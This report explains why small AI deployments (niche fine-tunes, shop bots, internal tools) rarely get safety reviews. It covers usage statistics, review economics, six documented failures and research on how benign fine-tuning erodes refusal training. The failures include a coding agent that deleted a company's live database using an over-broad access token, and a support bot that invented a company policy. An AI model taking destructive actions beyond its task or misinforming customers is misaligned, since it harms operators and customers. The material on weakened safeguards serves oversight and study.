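# Overseeing AI deployments that are too small to get their own safety review

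## What low-traffic deployments are and why they go unreviewed

An AI deployment is an AI system set up for a particular use, with its own instructions, data, tools or extra training. Most organisations start with an existing language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and follow instructions), adapt it, and offer it to customers or staff. Many thousands of deployments can use the same model, and a deployment can go wrong in ways that the model alone does not. For example, a model that generally handles refund questions well will still misinform customers if a shop has given it an outdated refund policy.

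A safety review is the obvious way to look for such faults before they hurt anyone. A reviewer reads the deployment's instructions, checks which data and tools it can reach, tries to make it fail, and writes down what to fix. A low-traffic deployment gets so little use that its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, won't pay for the skilled work a dedicated review takes. Whether a deployment deserves a review depends on the harm it could do as well as the number of users. A bot that advises forty people on medicine doses may well deserve one, while a bot that tells four thousand people a shop's opening hours probably doesn't.

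### Fine-tunes, shop bots and office tools

Low-traffic deployments come mainly as niche fine-tunes, small-business bots and internal tools.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to suit a particular use. Anyone with modest hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (its "weights") are free to download and run on one's own machines. Most of the public activity happens on Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing such models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models there, including that of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree contained IBM's original and 146 derivatives, many of them made by open-source developers. Eighteen descended directly from the original: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, which store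 the model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Two of the five fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and the tree spanned five generations. Any testing IBM did was on the original. Someone who downloads a later derivative gets weights that several strangers may have changed since, often with little explanation. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models on the hub had no model card (the page on which an uploader describes a model and its limits), and that cards tended to get shorter and more formulaic from parent to offspring.

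Small-business bots are less publicly documented, so this example is invented. A bicycle shop pays a monthly fee to a chatbot builder, pastes in its price list and return policy, and puts a chat window on its website. The bot holds about 300 conversations a month. The owner tried a dozen questions before switching it on and has looked at the logs twice since.

An example of an internal tool, also invented, is a language model that an employee at an eleven-person lettings agency has connected to the shared folder. It summarises repair reports and drafts replies to tenants. Tenants receive the replies, but nobody outside the agency knows the tool exists.

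### Who stands behind a deployment

Up to four parties are involved in each of these deployments. The model provider trains the underlying model and offers it through an interface or as downloadable weights. The platform is the service on which operators build or publish their deployments, such as a chatbot builder, an app store or a model hub. The operator (EU law says "deployer") chooses the purpose, supplies the instructions and data, and decides when the system goes live. The user is the person who interacts with the system.

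One company can hold several of these roles. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note that OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, while Mistral developed Mistral Large and Microsoft hosted it for other firms to build on. They single out the host, whoever runs the model on its machines, because all the traffic passes through it. Operators and users tend to expect privacy from a host, but it may still process their data anonymously to look for abuse. If an operator rents cloud servers to run an open-weight model, the cloud provider is still a kind of host. If the operator uses its own hardware, there is no outside host, and Stein and colleagues expect that information about use would be difficult to collect at scale.

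| | Granite fine-tune | Bicycle shop's bot | Letting agency's tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | IBM | A company selling access to its model | The same, or a publisher of open weights |
| Platform | Hugging Face | The chatbot builder | Often none |
| Operator | Whoever downloads and runs the model | The shop | The agency |
| User | The operator's customers or staff | Shoppers | Eleven employees |
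| Who could read the conversations | The operator, and any host it rents from | The shop, the builder, and the model's host within its privacy terms | The agency, and the model's host if there is one |

The bicycle shop knows its returns policy but very little about how language models fail. The model provider understands those failures but knows very little about the shop's policy, and it has no particular reason to look at one shop among its customers. Someone who trains and publishes a fine-tuned model may also never learn who runs it, or whether anyone does.

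### How many there are

No one seems to have counted low-traffic deployments directly. Public model hubs provide the best data on one part of them, fine-tuned and other open-weight models, and business surveys provide imprecise data on the rest.

The most recent detailed crawl of Hugging Face is in *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies what makes a model popular. The crawl found 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Excluding those less than 180 days old, to give each model time to find an audience, left 1,935,844. Excluding repositories smaller than 300 MiB, because these often held no model files, left 967,002. Only 66,909 of those had two or more likes, so about 900,000 sizeable models had been public for six months or more without getting a second like. The size filter probably makes this an undercount of niche fine-tunes, because many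 people publish an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a larger model, and an adapter can easily be smaller than 300 MiB.

But someone can run a model every day without clicking "like", and *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a guide to choosing among models, cautions that likes do not necessarily indicate how much a model is used. Among the 66,909 models that remained after filtering, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and monthly downloads, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

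Downloads are a closer measure of use, and they are very unevenly spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 lifetime downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The 2,875 models that had ever ranked among a week's 200 most downloaded accounted for 49.6%. The roughly one million models with fewer than 200 downloads shared the remaining 2.4%, an average of roughly fifty each.

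According to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a later Hugging Face analysis, covering January to August 2026, found that 85.6% of 2.96 million public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That would leave about 426,000 models with 200 or more downloads, half the number Longpre and colleagues had counted a year before. Lifetime totals don't shrink, so unless uploaders deleted a large number of models, the two counts must have used different rules. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the share below 200 at about half, in line with the 55% implied by the earlier data. Between about half and 86% of public models therefore have very little recorded use.

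Even a clean download count is a poor measure of live use, because it can be too low or too high. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that a firm can download a model once and serve many people from a copy on its own servers. Automated test pipelines and bots, on the other hand, fetch the same files repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose test routine keeps downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. Lambert and Brand find that other usage data follow the same trends as downloads, but they looked at some 1,500 mainline models from well-known developers. There is no such cross-check for a fine-tune with sixty downloads. All sixty could come from one person's scripts, or one could be from a clinic that now runs the model for every patient.

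None of this touches the bicycle shop or the letting agency, whose deployments appear on no public hub. Here the evidence is official statistics on firms' use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. For firms with four or fewer employees the share was under 20%, and for those with 250 or more it was 37%. Both have risen since. The software developer Simon Willison charted the same survey up to early October, averaging six rounds at a time; Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, has 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine and 40.7% for the largest. (Comparisons over time need care. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI in "producing goods or services"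 to AI in any business function, and since 19 October 2026 an executive order has had it asking about "Super Intelligence" instead.)

In Europe the gap between small and large firms is wider. In 2025, 17.0% of small enterprises used AI, compared with 30.4% of medium ones and 55.0% of large ones, according to European Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide*. Across all sizes, the share rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Such figures can become outdated within a year. The Finnish share rose 17 percentage points in a single year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

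"Using AI" is much broader than running a deployment. A florist who asks a general chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user in these surveys but doesn't run a deployment. One firm can also run several deployments, and its management may not know about all of them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without the firm formally adopting it. This kind of informal use can develop into an internal tool.

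A Eurobarometer survey reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) found that 42% of small, medium and mid-cap companies used AI or "algorithmic management", a wider category that includes scheduling and performance software. Of those users, 47% applied it to customer service, the most common application, and most called their use limited and experimental. When asked about obstacles, 50% of companies named high investment costs and 48% named a lack of expertise. A company short of both money and expertise is unlikely to commission a safety review.

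### Why a review rarely pays

Suppose a firm has the money. Whether it should spend it depends on a simple comparison. The cost of a review is more or less fixed: it takes about as long to examine a bot with 300 conversations a month as the same bot with 300,000. The harm that a review can prevent grows with every conversation. Leaving aside who suffers the harm, a review is worth its cost only when

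p × h × n × s > C

where p is the chance that the deployment has a fault, h the average harm per use if it does, n the number of uses before the review goes out of date, s the share of the harm that the review would prevent, and C the cost of the review.

In a made-up example, the bicycle shop's bot has a 2% chance of having a serious fault. The fault would show in one conversation in 200 and cost somebody $1,000 each time, so h is $5. The shop has 300 conversations a month, or 3,600 a year, and a review stays valid for a year and prevents half the harm. The review would therefore prevent an expected $180 of harm, but four hours of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour would cost $400. The review would break even at 8,000 conversations a year. For a chain of shops with a hundred times the traffic, the same $400 review would prevent an expected $18,000 of harm.

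The calculation so far includes everyone's losses. An operator deciding for itself will count only the losses it bears, through refunds, lost custom or a lawsuit. If the operator bears a fifth of the harm and its customers bear the rest, the left side of the inequality shrinks to a fifth, and the operator's break-even point rises from 8,000 conversations a year to 40,000. For deployments between those two figures, a review prevents more harm than it costs, but the operator loses money by paying for it. At 20,000 conversations, for instance, a $400 review prevents $1,000 of harm but saves the operator only $200.

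The operator's share of the harm depends on the kind of deployment. When an internal tool garbles a repair report, the agency mostly hurts itself, so it has some incentive to check the reports, though less to check the letters to tenants. The shop's customers bear more of the harm from its bot's mistakes. Someone who fine-tunes a model as a hobby and gives it away has no revenue to lose and may never hear of the damage, so they have hardly any incentive to check apart from pride.

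### A pool of 10,000 deployments

The owner of a single shop is right to skip the review, since it would cost more than it saves, even counting every customer's losses. Skipping reviews becomes a problem because there are so many shops.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 deployments, each has 300 conversations a month, and 200 of the deployments have a fault that appears in one of every 200 conversations. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of how often real deployments fail. The pool produces 3 million conversations a month. About 300 of them go wrong, or one in 10,000, which is an average of 1.5 per faulty deployment.

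Having people read every conversation, at three minutes each, would take 150,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than 900 readers. Even if they never missed a bad conversation, they would spend 500 hours for each one they found. Software could read the same traffic for a small fraction of the readers' wages. At 2,000 tokens per conversation (a token is the word or piece of a word in which language models process text), it comes to 6 billion tokens a month. Reviewing each deployment once, at four hours each, would take people less time than reading everything, 40,000 hours in total, or 250 people working for a month. But 9,800 of the 10,000 reviews would be of deployments without such a fault, and the work would start again whenever operators rewrote their instructions or the model provider swapped in a new model.

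At the shop's values of $1,000 per failure and $100 per hour, the faults do $3.6 million of harm a year. Reviewing the whole pool isn't worth the cost, because it would take $4 million to prevent $1.8 million of that harm. Without a cheaper check, the full $3.6 million of harm continues. A check that prevented as much harm as the four-hour review would be worth buying for less than $180 per deployment per year. Operators who bear a fifth of the harm would buy it voluntarily only if it cost less than $36.

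Those ceilings are proportional to the fault rate, the least certain number in the calculation. If one in five deployments had a fault of this kind instead of one in fifty, the ordinary four-hour review would prevent $1,800 of harm a year at each deployment, more than four times its cost. That benefit is to society as a whole. The bicycle shop, which bears a fifth of the losses, would still lose $40 on the review.

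## Recorded failures and what the records miss

The share of faulty deployments in the pool of 10,000 was an assumption. Records of real failures seem a natural place to look for a better number. Reporters, security researchers and annoyed customers have documented a fair number of failures in small or lightly watched deployments, and the table below lists six. Some of the operators are large (McDonald's restaurants recruit through one of these systems), but no operator found the fault through a routine check. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight, which makes every check look more obvious than it was.

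| Deployment | What went wrong | Who noticed | How long the fault had run | Known cost | Cheap check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS's coding agent, 2026 | Deleted the live customer database | The founder | Nine seconds; the over-powerful access key was older | 30 hours of disruption | A key that works only on the test system |
| Weapons detector at a Baltimore-area school, 2025 | Mistook a bag of chips for a gun | People at the scene | Unknown | Police handcuffed a student | A person looks at the image before armed police respond |
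| Cursor's support bot, 2025 | Invented a one-device rule | Customers | Unknown | Reported cancellations | Test questions about rules that don't exist |
| McHire hiring bot, 2025 | Left millions of applicants' chats open | Two outside researchers | Possibly since 2019 | Researchers viewed five applicants' details | Try common passwords; close idle accounts |
| New York City's MyCity chatbot, 2023–2026 | Advised businesses to break the law | Journalists | Six months before the first report, over two years in all | Nearly $600,000 to build | Thirty questions with known legal answers |
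| Tessa, an eating-disorder charity's bot, 2023 | Gave dieting tips | An activist who tried it | Unknown | The charity withdrew the bot | Test chats by someone posing as a patient |

### Five causes

Wrong facts are the most familiar cause of failure. New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules, and reporters tested it early the next year. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. These errors were obvious, and an employee who knew the rules could have written thirty questions to check for them in an afternoon.

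The bot that answered support emails for Cursor, an AI coding tool, made a different kind of factual error by inventing a company policy. In April 2025 customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to support, the bot, called "Sam", replied that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. According to eWeek, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy. The AI Incident Database entry *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* mentions subscription cancellations. *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, attributes the logouts to a software bug on slow connections and also reports refunds and a new label on AI-written replies. A security executive quoted in Fortune compared the case with Air Canada's, whose chatbot had described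 a refund policy that did not exist.

Test questions drawn from the company's real policies would have caught MyCity's errors but probably not Sam's, because such questions wouldn't cover rules that don't exist. The test set also needs questions whose correct answer is "we have no such rule" or "I'll ask a colleague".

An accurate answer can still be wrong for the person reading it. At the end of May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after the activist Sharon Maxwell published the chatbot's advice on counting calories and running a calorie deficit. Many diet websites give the same advice, but it is dangerous for someone with anorexia, and a test that only checked facts would have passed it. Testers need to write down who the users are before they can test for unsuitable advice.

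Excessive permissions turn an ordinary mistake into a serious one. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. An AI coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when a login failed. To fix the problem, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

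Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token (a password for programs) on the user's machine, and the token gave it access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process did not make clear which one to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Either a narrower token or the delay would have spared PocketOS most of the trouble, even if the agent had made the same bad guess.

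The school's weapons detector had no access to any database, but its output led to an armed police response. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's error as ordinary and attributes the severity to the surrounding procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm before armed officers arrived. This was also a permissions problem, because the school gave the alarm more authority than its accuracy justified.

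The McHire case had little to do with AI. Paradox.ai supplied the hiring chatbot, Olivia, which 90% of McDonald's franchisees used to screen applicants. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours reviewing the system after seeing complaints on Reddit about nonsensical replies. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how they tried to manipulate the bot and failed, then logged in through the staff page with "123456" as both username and password. There they found a function that fetched an applicant's record by number. Their own test application was number 64,185,742 or so, and when they requested a lower number, they got a stranger's contact details. This flaw, in which a system returns any record whose number a user can guess, is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

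Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) adds that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019 and that the company's penetration tests, in which testers attempt a break-in, had missed the fault. It also says that most of the exposed chats contained no personal information. The company called the oversight an isolated incident, though Krebs on Security (2025) points to other recent breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam. A franchisee running one restaurant had no reason to try the supplier's staff login and could hardly have found any of this, whereas a single check by the supplier would have covered every restaurant.

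That forgotten account is also the clearest example here of abandonment after launch. MyCity only partly fits. The city chose to leave the bot online days after the first reports of problems, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems, and the site gained a warning not to use the answers as legal advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city's technology office continued to update the bot's data and review reports on its answers. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found the bot still unreliable more than two years after launch. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the bot replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC"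 could change its response. The bot left unanswered 23 of the 48 questions that the office thought it should have handled. The office had no plans to take it out of beta testing.

A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, finally shut the bot down in early February 2026 to save money. A member of his transition team had read the reporters' stories and suggested cutting it.

Six cases are too few to show which cause is most common. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and assigned each a main type of failure. Harm appeared most often alongside misuse and failures in governance or the deployment's setting, and less often alongside defects in the model. Jiao and colleagues treat this finding as provisional because their two annotators agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). If it holds, a model provider could test its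 model thoroughly and still miss much of what goes wrong in downstream deployments.

### Six filters between a failure and a record

The owner of a small bot could reasonably object that the cases in the table are all well known, which is how they came to be included. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a failure must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

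Suppose the bicycle shop's bot is one of the 200 faulty deployments in the pool. In one of every 200 conversations, it promises sixty days to return a bicycle, when the shop allows fourteen. At 300 conversations a month, it makes this mistake 18 times a year. At that rate, the 200 faulty deployments together fail 3,600 times a year. The shares below are invented, since nobody has measured them for small bots.

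| Filter | What has to happen | Assumed share that passes | Failures left, of 3,600 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The customer finds out that the answer was wrong | 20% | 720 |
| Attribution | Somebody realises that the bot made the mistake | 50% | 360 |
| Recording | A log or screenshot survives | 50% | 180 |
| Disclosure | The customer or the shop tells someone outside | 10% | 18 |
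| Capture | A database picks up the report | 5% | 0.9 |
| Scope | The event meets the database's definition of an incident | 80% | 0.7 |

On these numbers, 200 faulty deployments together produce less than one database entry a year, and any particular one would appear about once in 280 years. Other guesses would change the result considerably, but because the shares multiply, one or two small shares are enough to leave almost no entries.

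The documented cases show several of the filters. Most customers who hear "sixty days" keep the bicycle and never learn that the promise was false. Those who do come back on day thirty may get an apology from a shop assistant who assumes they misread the website. The programmer who wrote to Cursor did not suspect that Sam was a machine, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), and other users took the email as confirmation of a real policy change. The error was attributed to the AI only when the co-founder publicly denied the rule. The subreddit's moderators later deleted the original post. By then it had drawn enough attention for news sites to quote it, but a similar complaint about a bicycle shop would have been lost.

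The shop has no reason to publicise its own mistake, and companies with far larger legal teams rarely publicise theirs. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the securities filings of the American-listed companies behind them, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Outsiders can also struggle to report a fault. Carroll and Curry found no security contact at Paradox.ai and ended up emailing people there more or less at random.

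Incident databases rely mostly on news reports. A one-star review in Finnish that mentions a chatbot's confusing answers is public, but no reporter writes it up, so it is unlikely to reach a database. If it did, an editor would still have to decide whether a dispute over a returned bicycle is an AI incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if an AI system led to harm, and records plausible future harm separately as a hazard. A chatbot's false promise that the shop honours might count as an incident under one definition but not the other.

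### Why a count is not a failure rate

The number of incidents in a database is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful failures per use × share of failures recorded

Mengesha and colleagues call the number of uses "exposure", which for the pool is 36 million conversations a year. With one failure per 10,000 conversations and one record per 5,000 failures, the formula gives the 0.7 entries above. Calculating the failure rate from the number of entries requires knowing both the exposure and the share of failures that get recorded, and for small deployments both are unknown.

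The trend in recorded failures is no easier to interpret than the total. Even if operators halved the failure rate per conversation, recorded failures would triple if customers used the bots three times as much and newspapers became twice as likely to report each failure.

Something close to this seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm, which Mengesha and colleagues use as their worked example. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. They separately estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated about 12 million conversations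 and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses grew by a factor of 1.7, but their share of conversations fell from 60% to a third.

These estimates are rough because they apply figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot in the country, and Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation gives a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data are too uncertain to classify. Even these estimates were possible only because OpenAI had published how often such conversations occur and how its models handle them. No chatbot builder seems to have published anything similar about the small businesses on its platform.

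MyCity is a rare small deployment whose total usage is known, thanks to the Comptroller's audit. Users asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or roughly 1,100 a month. That is not far above the bicycle shop's traffic, though MyCity served all of New York City. The auditors and the technology office still disagreed about how well it worked. Seventy users had rated an answer, and 50 of the ratings were negative. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and got 71%, while the office divided by all responses and got around 2.25%. Neither figure measures how often the bot failed, because most people who get a bad answer don't rate it, some of them don't know it was bad, and people who do leave ratings may be more annoyed than average.

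The office and the auditors also disagreed about the bot's accuracy. The office claimed over 95%, but the auditors recalculated it as a share of the questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. At 1,100 questions a month, the auditors' range would mean that about 80 to 170 questions a month did not get an accurate answer. The OECD monitor's entry, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), records the bot's errors as a single event, dated to the news coverage six months after launch.

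### Who gets into the databases

Many of the gaps in the two main databases come from how they collect their material. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors submit what they come across in the news, though some run keyword alerts or use translation tools to search in other languages. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident.

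The OECD monitor is larger and mostly automatic. It takes clusters of news articles from a media-intelligence service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. On the same date, it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so when a newspaper returns to a story a month later, the monitor may list it as a new event. It also includes general articles about a type of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the 85 self-harm entries, four individual cases remained.

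The same database can therefore overcount the incidents that get reported and miss nearly all the others. Mengesha and colleagues expect news-based databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic events that are reported in English and whose victims have the means to complain. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language, a harm that would probably go unrecorded. All six cases in the table of failures are American.

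Data from Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence on company size. They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and could match 1,901, about a fifth, to securities filings. Those 1,901 involved companies from a group of only 328, a striking concentration given how many businesses now use AI. This could reflect biased reporting, but it doesn't prove it, because the group includes firms like Alphabet and Meta, whose systems reach billions of people and would produce many incidents even if reporting were perfectly even. Separating the two explanations would require the number of uses, which is again missing.

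Small operators do appear in the records when something makes them newsworthy. Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views. But early publicity can leave an early version of events in the record. According to a report captured in the AI Incident Database, the deletion also wiped out the backups, and the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway later said the backups had only appeared to be gone, and both Railway and Crane say the data was recovered. It is also hard to learn from the databases whether anyone repaired a fault. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied the responses to 9,705 database entries, using one media article for each, and caution that a reported response may be only an announcement.

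None of the six cases involves a hobbyist's fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. People who run such models at home often have no supplier to complain to, so the absence of these models from the table is very weak evidence that they are safe.

Security vendors publish surveys of firms, including British ones, about AI agents that have misbehaved, but these surveys are weak evidence. The vendor that pays for the survey usually sells a remedy, and "misbehaved" can cover both a clumsy summary and a deleted database. Asking firms directly may avoid some of the filters, but the first two still apply, because managers can report only the failures that somebody noticed and blamed on the agent. The surveys also usually report the share of firms affected, which counts a company with one bad output in a million the same as a company with one in ten.

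## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Before releasing a model, a provider usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a convincing death threat. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model can weaken that training by accident, even with harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, after training GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on everyday questions and answers. The problem affects people who publish fine-tunes on Hugging Face and any firm that trains a model on its own records. It doesn't affect the bicycle shop, because pasting a returns policy into a chatbot builder doesn't change the model's parameters.

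Suppose the letting agency fine-tunes a small open-weight model on 5,000 of its old replies to tenants. For each tenant's message, the training program compares the model's prediction with the reply the agency actually sent, then adjusts the parameters to make that reply more likely. It often goes through the full set several times. The program minimises only the error on the agency's replies, so it keeps an adjustment that reduces this error even if the model also becomes slightly less likely to refuse a harmful request. Every example shows an answer, so none of them counteracts this by training the model to refuse.

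The agency then tests the model by having an employee ask it twenty questions about boilers and deposits. The replies sound right, and the error reported by the fine-tuning software has fallen. To notice any loss of safety, someone would have to ask the model for something harmful, such as a death threat, and staff at a letting agency have no reason to do that.

How much weakened safety training matters depends on who can use the model. Eleven employees drafting letters will rarely send it a harmful request, but a public chatbot will probably get a few, from bored teenagers or people in distress.

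### How large the loss is, and how much the scores vary

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two public datasets of ordinary questions and answers. Each run made five passes through 14,624 examples. They repeated every run with five random seeds, numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the examples. After each pass, they gave the model 440 harmful requests and measured its harmful compliance, the share of those requests it carried out. Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, and further passes either raised it again or left it high.

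The scores also varied widely by chance. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this variation came from randomness in training and some from sampling, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user one time and wrote a xenophobic rant another time. If an operator tests a fine-tune once and finds it five points worse than the original, the difference could easily be noise. A good score is also weak evidence about the next version, even if the operator trains it on the same data.

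When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, at $17 to $38 per run, harmful compliance instead fell below that of the original model. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards during training or when the model answers, but they couldn't tell which. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions. A small firm that fine-tunes through a provider may therefore get some protection that a hobbyist training a model at home does not.

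A model can lose most of its refusals and still seem about as capable as before. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied models that answer spoken questions. One of them, Kimi-Audio, originally complied with 4.6% of the harmful requests in a test called AdvBench, and with 58.1% after training on harmless factual questions, a rise of 53 points. On a second test, SafetyBench, the rise was only 10 points. Another version of Kimi-Audio, trained on a different set of harmless questions, lost 5.3 points of accuracy on a reasoning test, while its compliance on AdvBench rose by 61 points. The paper compares the 5-point loss with the 53-point rise, but the two figures come from different versions of the model.

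These figures probably overstate the risk to a typical user, because Roh and colleagues picked the quarter of the data whose internal representations in the model were closest to those of harmful requests. Harmful compliance was 5.4% after training on a random quarter, 2.9% after a random half (lower than before training), and 32.7% after a random three quarters. An operator would have trouble spotting the risky examples by reading them, since one of the closest matches to a request for hacking instructions was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed.

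### Why refusals fade

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues supports this. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on them using the same procedure as before. The model had little new to learn, and harmful compliance ended only slightly above where it started. Something in the datasets' own answers, either their content or their format, therefore seems to cause most of the damage. Alssum and colleagues also found that showing the model old safety examples during training prevents nearly all of it. That is weaker evidence for forgetting, because such examples would probably help whatever the cause.

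A second explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests but has become more willing to answer everything. *DataShield* (2026) reports this for text models. Roh and colleagues found something similar in audio models, where an internal signal associated with refusing collapsed after fine-tuning. They believe that text models, unlike audio models, also become worse at recognising harmful requests, which contradicts *DataShield*. Their measurement is also unreliable for one model, because they defined its refusal signal by comparing 519 refusals with only one case where the model complied.

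Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked at the parameters themselves. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning and θₜ for those after t steps, the model has drifted by θₜ − θ₀. They measured how far this drift goes in a "danger" direction d, which points from the original model towards a deliberately unsafe version:

danger drift = (θₜ − θ₀) · d

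Danger drift grew throughout fine-tuning on harmless data in all six combinations of model and dataset tested. In one of them, Qwen3-8B drifted quickly at first while its safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped sharply to below 1. If that pattern is common, a fine-tuned model could pass a safety test and then fail it after slightly more training.

The drift account is descriptive, though. Harmless training and unsafe training both reward the model for answering, which could explain some of the overlap even if there is no special direction for danger. *SafeTune* (2026), a library of repair tools, also cites a finding that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from changes affecting ability. There is good evidence that training on new answers weakens refusals, but how this happens inside the model is still unclear.

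### Fine-tunes that people actually publish

Researchers chose the training data in all of these experiments. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used fine-tunes that other people had put on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and cut these to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. A language model then graded how well each model card described the task, method, data and safety. They picked a varied set by hand from the best-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had removed safeguards. Their main comparison covered eight models from a Llama family and four from a Qwen family.

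This is far from a random sample. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models on the hub have no card, and those models could not have been selected. One of the eight Llama models is the raw model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, not a fine-tune. Han and Takahashi say that their averages don't estimate a rate for the hub.

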